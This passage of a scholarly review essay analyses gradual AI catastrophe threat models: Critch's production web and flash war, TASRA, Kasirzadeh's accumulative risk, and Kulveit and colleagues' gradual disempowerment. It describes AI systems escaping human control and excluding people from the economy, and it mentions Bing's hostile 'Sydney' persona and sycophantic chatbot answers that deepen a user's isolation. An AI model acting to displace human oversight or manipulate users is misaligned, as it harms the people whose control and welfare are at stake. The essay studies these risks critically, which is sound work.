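The firm has 5% of the market after one year, 2.5% after two and 1.25% after three. By then, 98.75% of output is automated, compared with 100% if the firm had automated from the start. The result is the same whichever of the ten firms refuses, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

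Having more firms refuse to automate wouldn't change the outcome much. If five firms refused and lost customers at the same rate, their combined share would fall from 50% to 6.25% in three years. But if customers liked buying from people, and the one refusing firm lost only 1% of its share each year, it would still have 9.7% of the market after three years and about half its original share after seventy. The process is therefore robust to changes in the number of firms that refuse, but sensitive to how quickly they lose customers. A tax that cancelled the cost advantage of automation could let the firm keep its 10%, and the other nine would have less reason to automate.

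### The flash war

Processes of this kind can also arise outside markets. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically by totally destroying the enemy and its allies. In another, people watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. In both versions, a system malfunctions and reports a false attack, and the war that follows kills everyone.

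The common process is the deterrence of major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that one could also call the war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he thinks an essential cause would remain, because the two countries distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. This view is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk, and Critch cites their work as a fairly agent-agnostic view. He complains that they pay little attention to the control loops that keep such dangers going.

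The version with people in it is less agent-agnostic than Critch suggests. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of American missiles, correctly judged it to be a false alarm, and reported it as one. Another officer might have passed the warning on. But the two superpowers had the same weapons and the same fears the next day, so Petrov's judgment may have stopped the process only once.

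A flash war could be over within hours, so a RAAP need not cause a slow catastrophe. Critch also describes a slow war in which both sides reluctantly keep building lethal robots until nobody is left. He thinks extinction might be less likely in a slow war because there would be more opportunities to make peace, but the process behind both wars could be much the same.

### Two explanations and their remedies

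Critch writes that if the production web destroyed humanity, there would be two ways to explain it. An agent-focused explanation is that many agents caused the disaster together, each playing a significant part but none primarily responsible. An agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure led to processes that gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

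The explanations lead to different remedies. If the agent-focused one is right, the remedy is to ensure that every agent has a strong enough preference against marginalising or killing people. If the agent-agnostic one is right, it is to reduce competition to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both kinds of remedy valuable and "arguably necessary". In the toy example, giving one firm better values changes 1.25% of output after three years. Giving all ten firms better values would work only if none of them gave way and no new firm entered the market. The tax would work whatever the firms valued, as long as someone could pass and enforce it.

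Christiano disputed this division of labour, arguing that if each company's AI were really aligned with its shareholders, the company would go on benefiting them. Critch acknowledges that, for his own remedy, someone still has to work out what level of competition is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one.

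Competition law could also get in the way, because it often forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Gilbert thinks catastrophe is most likely to come from certain kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. This proposal sounds like a call for more competition, but it is compatible with Critch's call for less if the new grounds go beyond prices, since low prices protect the companies in the production web from the law.

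Some RAAPs are good, and Critch would like more of them. He endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation, which might keep up with technology better than a single government agency could. He also recommends studying high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. On aircraft carriers, a well-known example, the crew changes constantly, but planes keep landing safely because the procedures and the habit of checking each other's work remain when people leave. Even races between companies can be useful, and Critch cites policy research showing that firms have sometimes competed to improve safety.

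### Where the idea came from

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had already written about two of the ideas in the production web. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he asked who keeps a system going when everyone hates it. His answer was "Moloch", an ancient god's name that he used for the situation itself, because no particular person is to blame. The essay isn't directly about AI, but more than one of Critch's colleagues thought of it when he described the production web. In 2016, Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without people and gradually comes to disregard human values.

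Critch's companies become an ascended economy in almost every respect. Critch adds an account of how the world gets there. He wanted to draw attention to the forces that keep the process running and to how little it matters who takes each step. Most importantly, an economy could ascend by several routes, so blocking one of them may achieve nothing.

Critch also credits work by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in which bad incentives are hard to separate from bad machines. Grace described a man called Bob whose AI offers him a deal: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". The deal suits Bob and the AI system's odd new values but is worse for everyone else, and it requires both a selfish user and a misaligned machine. Critch also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Critch suggests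 that building such a system is itself a RAAP, because engineers often respond to the problems caused by tight coupling by adding more of it.

Despite these precedents, Critch worried in 2021 that almost none of the researchers who thought in technical terms about existential risk from AI also thought that way about agent-agnostic processes. Computer scientists who train many AI systems together were already studying how alliances and "tragedies of the commons" emerge, and he hoped more of them would take an interest in human survival.

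### "Diffusion of responsibility" in 2023

Two years later, Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *TASRA* sorts the harms that AI could do to a whole society by who is accountable for them. It first asks whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types cover effects bigger than the creators expected, effects worse than they expected, harm they were willing to tolerate, deliberate harm by criminals, and deliberate harm by states.

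One of their Type 1 stories is about an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to reject applicants, and some innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work. More of them steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and news of each arrest makes later predictions more pessimistic. Everyone uses the tool as intended, but part of the population loses its economic and legal power. Critch and Russell then use the production web to argue that this could happen to all of humanity.

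The new version of the story changes some important details of the original. The companies' objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Automated companies also prefer to deal with each other because they can close deals faster. In the toy example, the firm that refused to automate would therefore lose suppliers as well as customers. The ending is also less certain. At best, people manage to shut the web down and then suffer decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, which would be terrible but might not be an existential catastrophe. At worst, people and the companies go to war, or humanity dies before it can organise a defence.

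Critch and Russell compare the growing dependence on the web to that of certain ants on the acacia trees they feed on. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and must protect the trees to survive. The fossil fuel industry may be a closer precedent, since people built it and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

Type 1 fits the production web well, but it isn't the same category as RAAPs. One of Critch and Russell's examples of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage, and a process that is so easy to reverse isn't very robust. A flash war is a RAAP, but it would probably count as military use by states rather than Type 1, because two identifiable governments set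 up the weapons.

The paper is much more specific about remedies than Critch was in 2021. Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms the way they regulate food and drugs. Nobody can taste a small amount of lead in one meal, but years of such meals can damage mental health, so regulators test food before people notice any harm. Algorithms could do damage that is just as hard for individuals to see. Companies might have to report how they use large amounts of computing power, as they already do for money or controlled substances.

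Each company might look harmless by itself, so Critch and Russell also want one or more institutions to watch how algorithms interact worldwide and to assess whether people can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. This would require a new technical discipline that draws on economics, law, engineering and political theory, as well as wide international agreement. If only some countries adopt strict rules, the rules may just determine where harmful algorithms operate, as they do in version 1c.

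### Industrial dehumanization

By October 2024, Critch had renamed the danger "industrial dehumanization" in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). In this scenario, machines gradually take over enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and humanity then dies from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. He expects this to happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, if people survive its arrival, and he considers it more likely than an early loss of control. The Doom Debates podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), on whether extinction would be fast or slow, presents industrial dehumanization as his most likely scenario.

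In the 2024 post, Critch links the idea to both of his earlier works and warns, in Christiano's phrase, that humanity could go "out with a whimper". Competition alone was enough to cause the catastrophe in the earlier stories, but Critch now also emphasises "successionism", the attitude of people who accept that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate the change and gain power from it until they die too.

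Based partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. This is one person's impression, and people who casually tell a colleague that humanity deserves to be replaced might act differently if it were about to happen. Still, successionism would fill a gap in the production web story by explaining why some people with power might not try to stop the process. It also makes the process a little less agent-agnostic, because the outcome depends on what certain people want. But Critch argues that successionists have many different motives and could work together without revealing which kind they are.

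Obedient AI wouldn't solve this problem, since it would also obey successionists. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch argues more broadly that no area of technical research, including AI alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of who applies the results and how.

Whether Critch counts an automated economy that kills people as industrial dehumanization depends on how it came to exist. In the discussion under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he explains that if AI systems first escaped human control and then built such an economy, he would classify the result as a loss of control. He regards the escape as the main cause because people would have had no way to avert extinction after it.

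Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve people and are of little use to machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well, so they would lobby for policies that protect human wellbeing. Critch wants humanity to act as a special interest group and achieve "regulatory capture" relative to machines. This would take worldwide coordination to give such industries permanent priority and restrain the extreme competition that AGI would otherwise make possible. In line with this proposal, he started a company that uses AI to collect patients' medical records and research their health questions.

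One reader asked how people could keep regulators on their side once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that he had no model for that, and that "almost by definition" people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. His plan is for people to use the power they have now to preserve the industries that will let them keep it. Another reader thought that machines could expand so much faster that anything specifically human would soon be a tiny part of the economy. A third was more hopeful and pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's power. On that view, the harder task is to get them to agree that extinction is coming and agree on how to prevent it, and AI might help with both.

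Healthcare companies would also need paying customers. If machines did nearly all the work and patients had no wages, hospitals could keep treating people only if someone else were able and willing to pay.

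## Kasirzadeh's accumulative existential risk (2024)

According to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many AI-driven disruptions interact and get worse over time. No single one threatens humanity's existence, but together they weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. Then a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The economy breaks down along with power grids, governments and public trust, whereas in Critch's production web the machines' economy thrives while people lose their place in it.

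Kasirzadeh posted her paper as a preprint in January 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version in March 2025. She compares the accumulative hypothesis to a frog that doesn't notice its water getting hotter. The comparison fits the gradual build-up but leaves out the trigger, because heat alone kills the frog. A closer match is a bridge that rusts for decades and then collapses under an ordinary lorry that it could have carried safely when new. Without the lorry, the rusty bridge might have stood for years.

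Kasirzadeh draws the decline as a zigzag, since society may partly recover from some disruptions while becoming more fragile overall. She compares the build-up of risk to greenhouse gas emissions and the growth of nuclear arsenals, where each addition seems minor but increases the danger.

### How small failures spread

Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She traces a catastrophe through four steps. A disturbance, or perturbation, starts the process. It spreads through a network of connected parts, and its effects compound as they combine or feed back on themselves. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

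An invented example from finance shows how the steps fit together. A company updates its credit-scoring software, and a bug makes risky borrowers look slightly safer than they are. Many banks buy the scores, so they all lend too much. While most borrowers are still paying, a rival company trains its own software on the banks' records and copies the mistake. Meanwhile, the extra lending pushes up house prices, which makes the loans look even safer. Then a small rise in interest rates does far more damage than anyone would have expected, as too many borrowers default at once and banks stop lending to each other.

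The example contains both ways Kasirzadeh thinks AI failures could compound. The rival's software is part of an error cascade, in which one system builds on another's faulty output. The house prices are part of a feedback loop, in which a disturbance returns to its starting point and grows stronger. Resilience can also decline without any errors. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the systemic environmental risks of AI, warns that communities may lose local knowledge that they and the ecosystems they manage depend on.

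Kasirzadeh focuses on the economic, political and military parts of the global system. Each has its own feedback loops. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. The three parts also affect one another. Economic decline could make voters easier to manipulate, and a government that feels threatened might spend more on military AI.

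A decisive catastrophe starts with one misaligned superintelligence, while an accumulative one starts with many AI systems that each cause local trouble. A superintelligence could reach every important part of society, so its effects would spread quickly. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters, such as banks or hospitals, and trouble passes between clusters only where they are connected. A decisive catastrophe accelerates from the beginning because every resource the superintelligence acquires helps it acquire more, and nothing holds it back. In the accumulative case, society can correct itself at first but gradually loses that ability.

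### The "perfect storm MISTER"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with MISTER, a thought experiment set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants help to run homes and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

Manipulation has made rational public debate nearly impossible. AI systems produce propaganda for each individual and adjust it based on the person's responses. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadly pathogens. Fakes are so good that people can't be sure a message from a friend is genuine. Democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, and many citizens censor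 themselves because they assume someone is watching. AI systems also unfairly single people out for scrutiny, often without explanation.

In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain themselves and even do creative work. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because corporations resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% hold over 70% of the world's wealth. The world has also split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technology and financial systems, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation.

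Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets crash. People protest and riot. After years of disinformation, they are too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make only minor errors, start to fail badly in the chaos. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which desperate or opportunistic groups may use AI weapons without legal limits. At the end of the story, recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

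The scenario shows how such a catastrophe could happen. It doesn't estimate how likely one is, and its figures for jobs and wealth are details of the story, not forecasts. A story with so many steps must be less likely than any one of them, but that doesn't count against the hypothesis, since other combinations of harms could have the same result.

The scenario's trigger is too big, though, which weakens it as an illustration. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it's hard to tell how much the earlier decline contributed. A smaller trigger would have made the point better, perhaps a regional blackout that the world could have handled in 2025 but not in 2040. Some of the harms also add little to the story. The pathogens play no part in the collapse, and Kasirzadeh lists rights infringement among its causes without explaining how it makes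 things worse.

### Could society recover?

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one place can quickly have global effects. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

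This is a good argument that a collapse could spread, but it doesn't answer the objection that people could recover. COVID-19 spread around the world, and then factories reopened and trade revived. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the route from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into steps that each need their own evidence. These include the spread of the damage, the failure of attempts to stop it and the failure to recover. People live in many different places and conditions, so some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. A recovery wouldn't have to restore today's institutions, as long as people could still build a viable future.

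Kasirzadeh could have made a stronger argument from interconnection. When the western Roman Empire fell, the eastern empire survived, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved much of the learning that western Europe lost. A global collapse might leave nobody outside to help. Recovery would then be slower, but still possible unless something actively prevented it. In Christiano's "bang", the surviving AI systems would prevent recovery. The MISTER scenario has no such obstacle, unless its wars are bad enough to prevent recovery themselves.

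Lost skills could be another obstacle. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose abilities as they rely more on AI. In the model, human skill drops suddenly beyond a critical level of AI capability, and taking the AI away doesn't restore it in the same way. If engineers had forgotten how to run a power grid without AI, a blackout could last much longer. But the paper treats the critical level as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. Even if it exists, people could relearn the skills over a generation or two, provided enough of them survived and had access to books.

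Kasirzadeh therefore makes a plausible case that an enormous catastrophe could happen, but she doesn't show that it would be permanent. She allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, accumulative catastrophic risk, and the evidence supports that version better.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The other objection is that the hypothesis has little practical use because so many interacting disruptions are too complex to track or predict. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage. She finds the paperclip story elegant but unrealistic, and thinks a more realistic account would show regulators which thresholds and warning signs to monitor.

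Even a realistic hypothesis is usable only if someone chooses what to measure and decides how much is too much, and Kasirzadeh gives no such numbers. She admits that researchers need better ways to identify thresholds, map feedback loops and calculate how small risks combine. She also recommends computer simulations using system dynamics, a method for modelling feedback over time. At present, a supporter could count almost any bad news about AI as part of the build-up, and any recovery as a temporary upturn in the zigzag.

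Ecologists and other scientists who study abrupt changes have found a more promising approach. As a system nears a threshold, it often recovers more slowly from small shocks and fluctuates more. A regulator could measure how long hospitals, payment systems and power grids take to return to normal after routine failures. If recovery times kept getting longer, that would be a reason to worry even if nobody could predict the trigger. Societies may not behave like ecosystems, and a new type of shock could arrive without warning. But the method would at least make the hypothesis testable, because recovery times that stayed the same or got shorter would count against it.

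Simulations of related ideas have begun to appear. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions lose capacity as they delegate work to AI. The loss becomes irreversible after 40 to 50 years under the most cautious assumptions, 15 to 20 under the middle ones and 8 to 12 under the most pessimistic. Ordinary countermeasures delay this by 5 to 10 years. The paper treats the existence of such a threshold as robust because all three runs produce one. But the runs differ only in the speed of decline, so they can't show that real institutions have a threshold. The model also covers only part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the weakening of institutions. A proper test would have to apply the same shock to weak and strong societies and compare the results.

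Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but there is also little reason so far to think it is more plausible.

### Resistance and repair

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the feedback loops in Kasirzadeh's account only make the danger worse. Societies also have negative feedback, which slows or reverses a change. For example, the Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Skilled workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Fear of future AI could itself cause a "social singularity", the paper's term for an upheaval that changes how people develop and use the technology. The outcome could also vary greatly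 between countries. The European Union, for instance, has stricter AI laws than the United States and a long tradition of protecting workers.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does consider self-correction. She argues that society's capacity for it declines, and her scenario is full of riots and wars. But most of this unrest comes after the blackouts. She doesn't explain why, after so many job losses in the 2030s, people couldn't vote for higher taxes on AI companies or force change in some other way. Manipulation and surveillance might have kept them from organising, but then the scenario depends heavily on how well those methods work.

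Resistance wouldn't necessarily help. *Why do we need social singularity?* acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power and delay change for decades. The split between countries could do good as well as harm, since two blocs with separate technology are less likely to suffer the same software failure but may be more likely to go to war. Kasirzadeh mentions only the harm.

### Joining AI ethics to existential risk

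People who work on bias, privacy and job losses often see talk of human extinction as a distraction, while people who worry about extinction often see those problems as less urgent. Kasirzadeh wants to bring the two groups together. If everyday harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, reducing them is also a way to reduce existential risk.

She blames part of the division on what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Researchers and regulators use separate frameworks for social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks, which leaves blind spots where dangers can build up unnoticed. Suppose one team studies deepfakes and counts the victims of fraud, while another tests whether AI could help attackers shut down a power grid. Neither team asks whether people who no longer trust official messages would follow instructions in a blackout.

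Researchers in the two camps could also share methods. Some first tried to make AI systems interpretable so that people could check them for unfair decisions, and similar work now aims to detect dangerous behaviour. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that job losses, weaker learning and unequal access to AI belong in AI safety because they could contribute to polarisation and instability. However, Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and an unfair hiring system deserves attention even if it never contributes to a collapse.

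Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for developing AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends distributed monitoring. Different bodies would watch different sectors, share what they find and look for signs that the total damage is approaching a threshold, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches in a tiered system. Critch and Russell proposed similar institutions for tracking how algorithms interact.

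Some accumulating harms would be very hard to monitor. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative AI risk" for the effects of everyday AI use, particularly of chatbots, without claiming that these effects threaten humanity's survival. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether an argument proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer may be acceptable, but over many conversations the person may find it harder to consider other explanations. If the person becomes isolated, there is no dramatic incident to investigate, and the chatbot use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. An average across all users could also hide a group that is doing badly. Li, Jiang and Liu suggest following people over time, since checking individual answers can't show that long-term use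 is safe.

Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on what it finds. In the MISTER scenario, governments would notice that nearly 40% of jobs had gone even without a new network of observers. They propose a basic income, but political constraints and corporate resistance prevent them from funding it properly. Monitoring would help most with hidden dangers, such as many hospitals relying on the same faulty software. For visible dangers, the oversight bodies would need the power to make companies change what they do or pay for the damage.

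### Vredenburgh and the survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) approach existential risk by identifying four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

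In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model works for decisive risks but not for what she calls "aggregative" ones. Danger from the widespread use of AI in connected institutions can remain even if AI never becomes extremely powerful. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that technical barriers stop AI progress, and one in ten of those futures still ends in an accumulative collapse. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would count the whole 20% as survival, so the total risk would be two percentage points higher than they thought.

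Vredenburgh also doubts that people would ban AI in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees about decisive risks, but thinks accidents may give little warning of accumulative ones. For example, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its trouble didn't prompt stricter rules. The system coped with each problem but eventually became too fragile to handle another.

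There is a moral difficulty as well. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would win support for a ban would be using the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change people's minds without being an existential catastrophe itself.

The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, may not help either, because the result depends on how many decisions they consider at once. One more AI system in a hospital adds very little risk and may save lives, so the principle would probably allow it. If decision-makers considered every planned use of AI together, the same principle might require them to stop. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose between these perspectives, and she doubts that politicians will choose the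 broader one, given the slow response to climate change.

She has more hope for stress tests. Since 2008, central banks have used them to check whether banks have enough capital and cash to survive a sudden shock. A similar test for AI might require a hospital to work without its AI systems for a day, or a city to practise restoring power by hand. Such tests could reveal weaknesses before an accident does. But governments and central banks were there to rescue the banks in 2008, and in an accumulative collapse the rescuers would be in trouble too.

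## Gradual disempowerment, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025)

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, published "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025 with Raymond Douglas and four others, including the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The paper describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose their say in what the economy produces. Nothing has to collapse for this to happen, and the economy may even grow faster than ever. Kulveit and his coauthors argue that it could happen even if AI improves in small steps and no AI systems ever conspire to seize power.

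Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The title is bolder, but the argument is essentially the same, and in the abstract they still claim only that the loss of influence "could" happen.

### The six claims

The original paper builds its argument from six claims:

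1. Large systems such as economies and governments respond to what people do and, on the whole, give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned with people. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
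4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A rich company, for example, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

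Claims 2 and 3 are central to the argument, and claim 4 is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) argues more simply that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less once human thought stops being useful.

The paper uses a cup of coffee as an example. A customer in a rich country can buy one because many strangers, mostly acting out of self-interest, grow, ship and brew the beans. They do it for money, which the customer has mainly because somebody needs the customer's work. Nobody designed this arrangement to protect people, and it's easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Governments and ideologies have done terrible things, but they have always needed people, and systems that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually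 collapsed.

Usefulness alone doesn't protect people, however. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. Workers gain influence when they can refuse to work, as strikers do, or to follow orders, as soldiers sometimes do. People can also do well without being useful. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. This is some evidence that votes could protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and whom governments still need, so their example doesn't show whether votes would protect a population in which nobody's work was needed.

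### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy mainly consists of people making things for other people. Consumers and workers sometimes influence it deliberately, through boycotts and strikes, but people influence it mostly through their ordinary purchases.

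Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may eventually do the complex tasks too, leaving people with no harder work to move to. It could also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, so people would lose influence as managers as well as workers.

Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI, as it does in Critch's production web, but Kulveit and colleagues also give other reasons. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow minimum-wage laws and pay social security contributions for human staff, but few such rules apply to AI. And if students expect machines to take over a job soon, fewer will train for it, and firms that can't find skilled workers will automate sooner.

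Wages might not give much warning, because workers' pay could peak shortly before they lose most of it. In a simplified model in the paper, which draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on labour's share:

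| | Total output | Labour's share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After AI, milder case | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| After AI, harsher case | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

In the milder case, workers earn two-thirds more than before, but their share of the economy has fallen by five-sixths. Firms that used to compete for their custom now have much bigger customers. In the harsher case, workers' absolute income falls too. With tenfold growth, this happens if labour's share drops below 6%, the share that would keep labour income at its original level of 60.

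In the harsher case, people who earn 50 instead of 60 can still eat, so they aren't yet absolutely disempowered. Rising prices could change that, even in the milder case, where workers earn 100. Suppose workers originally spent 30 of their 60 on food, housing and energy. AI companies also want land and energy, and they outbid everyone else until those necessities cost four times as much. The same basket now costs 120, more than workers earn. Markets might also stop supplying some necessities if the remaining customers can't pay enough. Entertainment could stay cheap and plentiful, because AI could produce it with few other resources. At the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues compare people to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

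People could live comfortably on shareholdings, government payments or a universal basic income even if labour's share of income fell to nothing. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards ends they chose.

But Sienicki and Sienicki count surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A population that receives 10% of output but could vote next year to take half doesn't meet this condition. The economic figures alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that people are permanently disempowered, because that also depends on whether government still answers to them.

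### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to cover beliefs, customs, values, art and media, and treat it as a kind of evolution in which ideas compete to spread. Until now, ideas have spread only through human minds, which has limited the harm they can do. Useful practices, such as a good recipe or the use of money, help the communities that adopt them. Communities with ruinous practices tend to fail, and the practices disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids marriage and sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost died out.

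AI systems can already write stories, recommend them and discuss them. If they take over most of this work, an ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined everybody who believed it. AI could also test many more variations of a story or idea than people can, and quickly find the most addictive entertainment or the most persuasive conspiracy theory. Societies took decades to learn to recognise spam and the dangers of social media, but they might have much less time to learn to deal with charming and intelligent propaganda bots.

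Even so, people have good reasons to let AI into their lives. Many can't find enough patience, affection or teaching from other people, and AI can provide all of these cheaply. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who avoids it will miss more of what their friends are talking about.

An early example of machine-friendly culture is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers reported on it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. It's a weak example of people losing control, though, because people did much of the spreading, the harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

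Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists create and share more elaborate work than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might flourish in the same way while AI systems produced and consumed most of what mattered. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer understand or benefit from the surrounding culture, and might be manipulated through it for purposes unrelated to their welfare.

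Culture is the hardest of the three systems to judge because it shapes what people want. If AI companions taught a generation to prefer AI companions, people in that generation would tell surveys they were satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but think people can still compare how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

Researchers have begun to collect data on one early step. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies patterns of disempowerment in real use of language models. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams win because they are faster or more capable, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. Suppose one columnist writes a column a week, and a rival publishes one every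 day by letting an assistant choose the opinions. Data on how people use assistants can show whether the rival's views have changed. To test the rest of the argument, researchers would need to know whether such columnists attract more readers and better jobs.

### The state

States need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about mass education and wider political rights. Even autocracies have had reasons to educate their people, and in South Korea and Taiwan that education helped lead to democracy about two generations later.

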